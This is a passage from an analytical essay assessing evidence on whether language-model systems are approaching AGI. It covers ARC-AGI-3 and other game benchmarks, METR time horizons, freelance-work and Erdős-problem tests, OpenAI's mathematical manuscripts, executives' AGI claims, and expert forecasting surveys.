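The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, so a supporter of the core claim can reasonably count it as an addition to a system still built around the LLM.

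With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win, but it now says it was wrong about frontier models. These models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

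ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are small, their rules never vary by chance, and each has a definite end. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model, but a score of 99.9% leaves a newer model almost no room to improve.

Systems that run without a frontier model are far behind. The foundation's competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, gives entries nine hours to run without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The paper attributes the low score more to perception than to planning. Perception cannot have been the main obstacle for the large models, because in one early trial a better harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a game from 0% to 97.1% without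 changing how the game looked.

### Practice on similar games

A team at Duke University developed that harness on three public games. It helped on one new game, but on another, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without it.

Training can give a model the same kind of advantage less visibly. A developer could use a program to generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, then train a model on them. The model would recognise much of a "new" game at first sight, and the training would count as experience under Chollet's measure. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model referred to the colours by ARC's numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned.

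Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model's lead on that benchmark may partly reflect this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check using Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two rivals, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It described the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize instead credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

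A vendor's experiment shows how prior knowledge can make a high score hard to interpret. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, let a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, read manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the public games, and the small model scored 96.42%. Reading a good manual is a useful skill, but the score is very little evidence that the model could have discovered the rules itself. For similar reasons, the foundation ignores results on the public games, and it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

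The foundation keeps the semi-private games unpublished, makes them differ from the public ones, and checks for overlap by asking whether one short program could solve two games. This rules out simple recall as an explanation for Astra's score, but practice on the genre remains possible, and a test like Witness would be the natural way to look for it.

### Pokémon, NetHack, chess and 3D worlds

Other game tests measure different abilities, and most use games described in the model's training data. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from the 1990s that takes a child a few dozen hours to finish. Claude received screenshots, some information from the game's memory and a place to keep notes. It won three of the eight badges, but spent days in one cave because it lost track of where it had been.

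Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, *Pokémon Blue*, that May. An independent engineer had built it a much more helpful harness, which turned the map into text, recorded the explored areas and called on separate copies of the model to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. The first full run still took about 800 hours. At one point the model searched for an item that exists only in later versions of the game, so its background knowledge could mislead it as well as help it. Because the harnesses differed so much, the two runs are weak evidence of which model was better.

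Newer models need less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake, using only the screen image, and Strands Agents reports that Claude Fable 5 also beat it from screenshots. Sol's win in a round of *Slay the Spire 2*, also reported by OpenAI, is more interesting because the game came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game was only partly new, since it is the sequel to a card game with years of published strategy guides.

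BALROG, a 2024 benchmark, tests models on six games, from simple navigation tasks to NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time and ends for good when the character dies. By mid-2025 the best models made a little over 40% of the possible progress on average, but only about 2% in NetHack. Models often failed to act on what they knew. For example, a model would explain when asked that eating rotten food is dangerous, but then its character would die from eating some. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show that knowing a game's rules does not guarantee playing it well.

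Kaggle's Game Arena, which opened in August 2025, has language models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament by beating Grok 4 four games to none. The models could not consult a chess program, and the weaker ones lost games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. Google has since added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing. A ranking among LLMs does not show how well any of them plays in absolute terms. Chess is also among the most written-about games, so it does not test how models handle an unfamiliar one.

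DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is closer to the older game-playing agents. It uses a Gemini model to play commercial 3D games, where it sees the screen, works a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as finding a campfire. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing, then had it practise on tasks that another Gemini model set and scored. It completed roughly two-thirds of its tasks, about twice as many as the first SIMA. It could also complete some tasks in games it had not trained on, though much less reliably. DeepMind said its main weaknesses were its short memory and its difficulty with long tasks and precise control.

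### Compared with the specialised agents

AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess. A person needs about 50 actions to complete one of the longer public levels of ARC-AGI-3, and Astra usually needs fewer than people do. Astra therefore needs far less experience within the game than AlphaZero did. Much of that difference reflects Astra's earlier training on a vast amount of text, which taught it about mazes, guards and switches before it saw the game.

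The older agents still reached a higher level of skill. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five beat the best opponents available, while Astra beat the median member of the public at puzzles meant to take no more than about 20 minutes. The LLM results give no evidence that a few hundred moves of practice could produce a champion at Go or Dota 2.

Astra, however, is broader than AlphaZero. Each of AlphaZero's networks could play only one game, while Astra used one set of weights to play every ARC game, write software and answer questions about law. Learning from scratch by trial and error was also briefly ahead on the ARC games. In a 2025 preview contest, a small network came first with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used RL to learn which actions changed the screen, then tried as many actions as it could to find a winning combination. A year later, a general-purpose LLM did far better with far fewer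 moves.

DeepMind's AdA had also learned new tasks with fixed weights, but only within the simulated world it had trained in. ARC-AGI-3 is much further from the text that LLMs mostly learn from, so Astra's success is stronger evidence that general training can support learning in an unfamiliar setting. How much stronger depends on how many similar games Astra had practised on. The test also doesn't measure whether learning lasts, because the Standard harness keeps notes only until the end of a game, and a model starts each new game with no experience of the format from earlier ones.

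## What language-model systems do in real work and research

An ARC game takes a person at most about 20 minutes and is scored automatically. Paid work usually takes longer, and somebody has to judge the result. Researchers have therefore tested LLMs on long software tasks, freelance projects and unsolved mathematical problems. In these tests the LLM works as an agent, which means it can run programs, edit files and take many steps before submitting its work.

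### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models but does not sell any, measures how long a software task can be before a model usually fails. It does this in four steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
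4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and an invented $b$ of 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The length is always human working time, so the model itself may finish much sooner.

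| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The uncorrected January 2026 figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024.

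METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find the length at which it would succeed half the time. With $b = 1$, a success rate of 60% on 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of 24 hours, and a rate of 70% implies 37 hours. If there were ten such tasks, a seventh success would add 13 hours to the estimate. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore shows only that the model was too capable for the tasks to measure its horizon reliably.

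### Freelance projects

METR's tasks all involve software or research. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers more kinds of work and uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 of these projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and animation. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200.

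Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. An agent has to complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with what a professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. In the first results, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about 6 projects (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index*). By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

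This seems to conflict with METR's results. With $b = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 58% of tasks that take people 11.5 hours. But the horizon describes software tasks, most of which a program can grade. An agent that produces an animation or a building plan has to notice visual faults that no program reports, and a client may reject the whole project over one of them.

All-or-nothing grading also lowers scores on the index, as it did on the arithmetic tests in the scaling studies. If a project has ten parts that must all be good enough, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each part right 69% of the time will complete 2.5% of such projects, and one that gets each part right 83% of the time will complete 16%. An agent that fails most projects might therefore still save a professional a lot of time.

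*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found steady improvement. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. Progress was mostly gradual and broad, as the core claim would predict, with little sign of models suddenly mastering narrow groups of tasks. However, the study included only text-based tasks that an LLM could plausibly help with, so the results do not show what share of all work models can do.

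Even a score of 100% on the RLI would leave part of most jobs untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already talked to the client, decided what the client needs and collected the right files. An employee often has to do all of this, and the client may later want something different.

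### Unsolved problems in mathematics

If a problem really is open, a model that solves it cannot have copied the answer. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, did not know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

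A later claim held up much better. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model found better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics.

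When a company reports that its model solved a problem, readers can't tell how many others it tried first. Epoch AI therefore had the problems selected in advance, asking Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose 68. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers.

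Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the benchmark's 68 problems and four other models solved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All its attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

Giving Astra more attempts at the same problem brought few new solutions. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three others in only some attempts. Most of the remaining problems got between two and five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

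The score probably understates Astra's ability to find proofs, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than discovering it. The proof about unit distances is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 separate results in almost every area of mathematics. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of these results and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October,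 many of them in this release.

One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean version of the proof passes the computer's check, which outsiders have repeated, and the theorem takes only nine lines to state, so an error in the statement would be hard to miss. But OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get this result, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to how long it took.

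Checking of the other manuscripts is far from complete. Leech and colleagues count full Lean proofs for about 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports about a third. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

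Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement is the intended theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

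Human mathematics contains mistakes too. The start-up Axiom Math used AI to formalise one enormous theorem in Lean and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The same technology could soon check the rest of OpenAI's manuscripts. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a theorem people had already proved. By November they could do it in 30 hours.

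Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a success rate from the release. The company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant. If each result answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems, or 6% counting only full solutions. But some questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself, in which case it could have picked ones it was able to answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed on.

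Critics also question how original such results are. Astra's earlier solution to another problem combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American credits it to patience in assembling existing pieces rather than a profound leap. Mathematicians make many of their own advances this way, and a theorem proved by combining existing ideas can still be new. If at least the formally verified results are new, they refute the idea that a system trained first on human text can only repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about fields where no program can check an answer, and Richard Sutton already treats mathematics as a special case.

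### Tools, human help and selection

In most of these cases, the system that succeeds or fails includes tools. The core claim allows for tools, and a mathematician who uses a computer algebra program is still doing mathematics. Human help is a bigger problem because it can supply the judgement that the model lacks.

Suppose a model lists twenty candidate enzymes, a biologist recognises the promising one, and the model then plans the experiments. The model has done useful work, but the biologist made the choice that determined whether the project succeeded. We could determine how much the model contributed only from a complete record of what people told it and when.

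Selective reporting can mislead readers even when no one helped the model. If a company publishes only successes, a model that fails nine times in ten looks reliable. Epoch AI's run avoids both human help and selective reporting, and its success rate is by far the lowest.

### Learning on the job

Critics of LLMs most often name continual learning as the missing ability. Suppose a bookkeeping agent learns from its employer that one supplier's invoices count freight twice. It could keep that information in three places:

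| Place | How the information gets there | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The employer or the agent writes it | Until the conversation ends or the harness removes it | Long prompts need a lot of computer memory |
| External notes | The agent saves it in a file | As long as the file exists | The agent has to know when to look it up |
| Weights | The developer trains the model on it | Until later training overwrites it | Training is slow and can damage older knowledge |

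A transformer stores far more detail about each token in its prompt than its weights hold about each token of its training text. For every prompt token, it keeps a key and a value in each layer. According to figures Dwarkesh Patel gave when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, this takes about 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B, while the weights hold less than a tenth of a bit per token of training text. Models can therefore quote their prompt accurately but recall most of their training text only vaguely. At 320 kilobytes per token, a prompt of a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights.

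Dario Amodei thinks longer prompts may be enough for an agent to learn a job. He told Patel that a million tokens correspond to days or weeks of human reading, and that extending the limit is an engineering problem. An agent that could hold a year of correspondence in its prompt might not need to change its weights to learn the job. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this view, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material.

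Karpathy doubts that this replaces lasting learning. He compares the prompt to a person's working memory during the day. He thinks that sleep turns the day's experience into changes in the brain, and that LLMs have no equivalent. Sutton would go further and have the weights change throughout an agent's life.

Written notes work well for the supplier's invoices, because the lesson fits into one sentence, but they work less well for skills. In a 2025 essay, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try. An experienced bookkeeper's sense that an account looks wrong may be similarly hard to teach through notes, though nobody knows how much office work depends on such skills.

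The tests in this section can't settle the disagreement, because each attempt starts without any memory of earlier ones. When METR runs a task eight times, the agent starts afresh each time. Epoch AI's agent can save notes during an attempt, but it doesn't have them in the next one. Astra solved one Erdős problem in one of three attempts, whereas a mathematician who had solved it once could do so again. An agent could get full marks on all of these tests and still repeat the same mistake with a client every week.

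## What companies declare and what experts say in surveys

Several technology executives have said that AGI is already here, even though AI agents can't yet learn on the job. Most researchers surveyed expect it to be decades away. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because they rarely mean the same thing by AGI and many of the researchers answered long before the executives made their claims.

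### Jensen Huang's short-lived company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI system would be able to "essentially do your job". By this Fridman meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

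Huang's reason was that Fridman had not said the company must last. He said an agent could create a simple app that a few billion people bought for 50 cents, and the business could then disappear. He did not name a company that had done this. He also put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman had first asked about AI doing Huang's job, which is running Nvidia, so Huang was in effect denying that AI could do it.

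### Greg Brockman's 70 to 80%

The following month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Kantrowitz a more cautious answer in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said he was "70-80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He used AGI to mean a system that could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for, even if it was much better at some than at others. He said that where to draw the line was currently more a feeling than a science, and his percentage does not come from a measurement.

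He was much firmer about the core claim, that text models would go all the way to AGI. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the debate about how far they could go. His example was a physics problem that a researcher had worked on for some time and a model solved in 12 hours. That is evidence of the model's ability in physics, but it does not show that the same design will eventually handle everything else.

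Brockman was also defending a business decision. OpenAI had just given up its video generator, Sora, because it lacked the computing power to develop both Sora and the GPT models, which have a different design. It kept image generation, which uses the GPT design. Brockman conceded that OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one approach.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

By 3 September Brockman had changed his answer. He ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. His main reason for believing this was Astra's ability to operate a computer. Fortune (2026) reports that he also told reporters AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the single moment he once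 expected.

OpenAI made no formal claim that Astra is AGI, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not say so. Days earlier, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Huang then announced that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, six months after saying it had already been achieved.

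OpenAI's own figures do not clearly meet the definition Brockman gave in April. Business Standard lists three tests of office and computer work:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow of several steps | 41.4% |

People would probably fail some of these tasks too, so Astra could match them without scoring 100%. But a system that fails more than half the workflows in AutomationBench can't yet do nearly all intellectual tasks on a computer, unless those workflows are unusually hard.

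OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a test of such work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The omission means OpenAI did not offer the most relevant evidence it could have produced, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five figures had changed, including Astra's rate of making things up, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

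In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that how a system stores memories, in its weights or in written notes, is a detail as long as it adapts to what the user needs. He is right under a definition of AGI based on performance, provided that notes turn out to be enough.

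### The replies

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. Brockman had already allowed for uneven abilities in April, when he said that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks.

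Johnson objects that the definitions of AGI are unstable. What counts as economically valuable, for example, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's threshold could change even if the machine did not. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it undermines a confident denial as much as it undermines Brockman's claim.

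The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose games Astra achieved its most striking result, was also cautious. One of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that he had used Astra and that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

Gary Marcus set out the broadest objection at the Royal Society in October 2025, eleven months before Astra. He argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while an LLM only predicts sequences, which is just one of the things a mind does. He therefore favours hybrid systems built from different modules. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now, and prefers specialised tools such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. R&D World contrasts his position with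 Brockman's plan to build everything on one model.

Marcus's description fits pre-training better than current agents. If an agent succeeds, he could credit its tools, while a supporter of the core claim could credit the LLM that decides how to use them. Giving the same tools to a much weaker model could separate the two explanations.

### What speakers stand to gain

The definition of AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI. Under its original agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate at least $100 billion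 in profits.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But the panel's confirmation would end the companies' revenue sharing. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

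By the time of Astra's launch, this link had apparently gone. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman he thought the definition was finally out of the Microsoft agreement. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His statement therefore had no contractual consequences for OpenAI, and nobody had to check it. A formal declaration under the 2025 terms would have been stronger evidence, because outside experts would have examined it.

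OpenAI can still gain from the phrase. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that Astra was released before a planned stock-market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were raising doubts about what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth. Huang's company sells the chips used to train and run such models, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them.

The sceptics have interests too. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and David Silver have founded companies whose value depends on LLMs falling short. Goertzel leads a foundation that promotes a different route to AGI. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and he has staked his reputation on the limits of LLMs for years. ARC Prize would have less reason to design new tests if it announced that AGI had arrived. These interests are a reason to rely on results that others can check, though they don't make anyone wrong.

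### Three surveys with different questions

Survey respondents have less at stake than the companies do. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 as part of a panel report on the future of AI research. It had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

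This result is evidence of what researchers thought about the scaling hypothesis, although it is unclear whether respondents counted RL on top of an LLM as a current approach or a new one. Critics often cite it as evidence that LLMs cannot lead to AGI, but the AAAI did not ask that. Someone who thinks an LLM needs only an added long-term memory could accept the core claim and still answer "unlikely", because adding a memory is more than scaling up.

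AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers when AI will reach a given level, by whatever method. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047. On a separate question, about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

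An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation also requiring businesses to adopt the machines, but AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. The wording is the more likely cause. The two questions went to different groups, and people may find it harder to imagine a machine doing a whole job than a single task. Sarma and colleagues also report that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

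The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record, expects it in 2047. An expert who gave both median answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%.

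| Who asked | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | When can machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | When can machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | When will AI beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 |

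The surveys can't confirm or contradict one another, because whether scaling will be enough and when AGI will arrive are separate questions. A researcher who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2032 would agree with the majority in the AAAI survey and give one of the earlier dates in the other two. Another might think that scaling will be enough but that the necessary data centres will take until 2050 to build.

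The definitions also explain much of the gap between the survey results and what executives say. The institute requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so its date for AGI depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. If AI outperformed top professionals in 199 of 200 occupations, AGI would still not have arrived. Huang's definition would be met if a single agent succeeded once, even by luck.

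### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until it arrives, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But some narrower predictions can already be checked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Forecasters had also expected models to take longer than they did to reach Chinchilla's score on MMLU.

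Predictions about jobs, by contrast, have overestimated AI's effect. Huang told Fridman that AI researchers had expected radiologists to be the first to lose their jobs. Software became very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists grew. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but this did not happen across the industry in that time.

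These few cases suggest that experts underestimate how quickly models will improve on well-defined problems and overestimate how quickly those improvements will change a whole occupation. If so, a forecast AGI date based on test performance is more likely to be too late than one based on changes in jobs. The surveys' definitions fall between the two, since they concern ability but describe it in terms of whole occupations or all human work.

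Survey answers also go out of date quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to rely on the 2023 answers as the latest from a large expert survey. AI Impacts published a new survey in September 2026, but its respondents had answered in December 2024. Since then, the longest software tasks that models could usually complete had grown from about an hour of human work to at least 16 hours.

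The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring of 2026 and still gave a median near 2050, so old answers only partly explain, at most, why surveys give late dates. Its recency also makes the panel's forecast the most useful of the three on when AI will master every kind of office work. The AAAI's question is the closest to asking whether scaling is enough, but its respondents had not seen most of the models that now provide the evidence.
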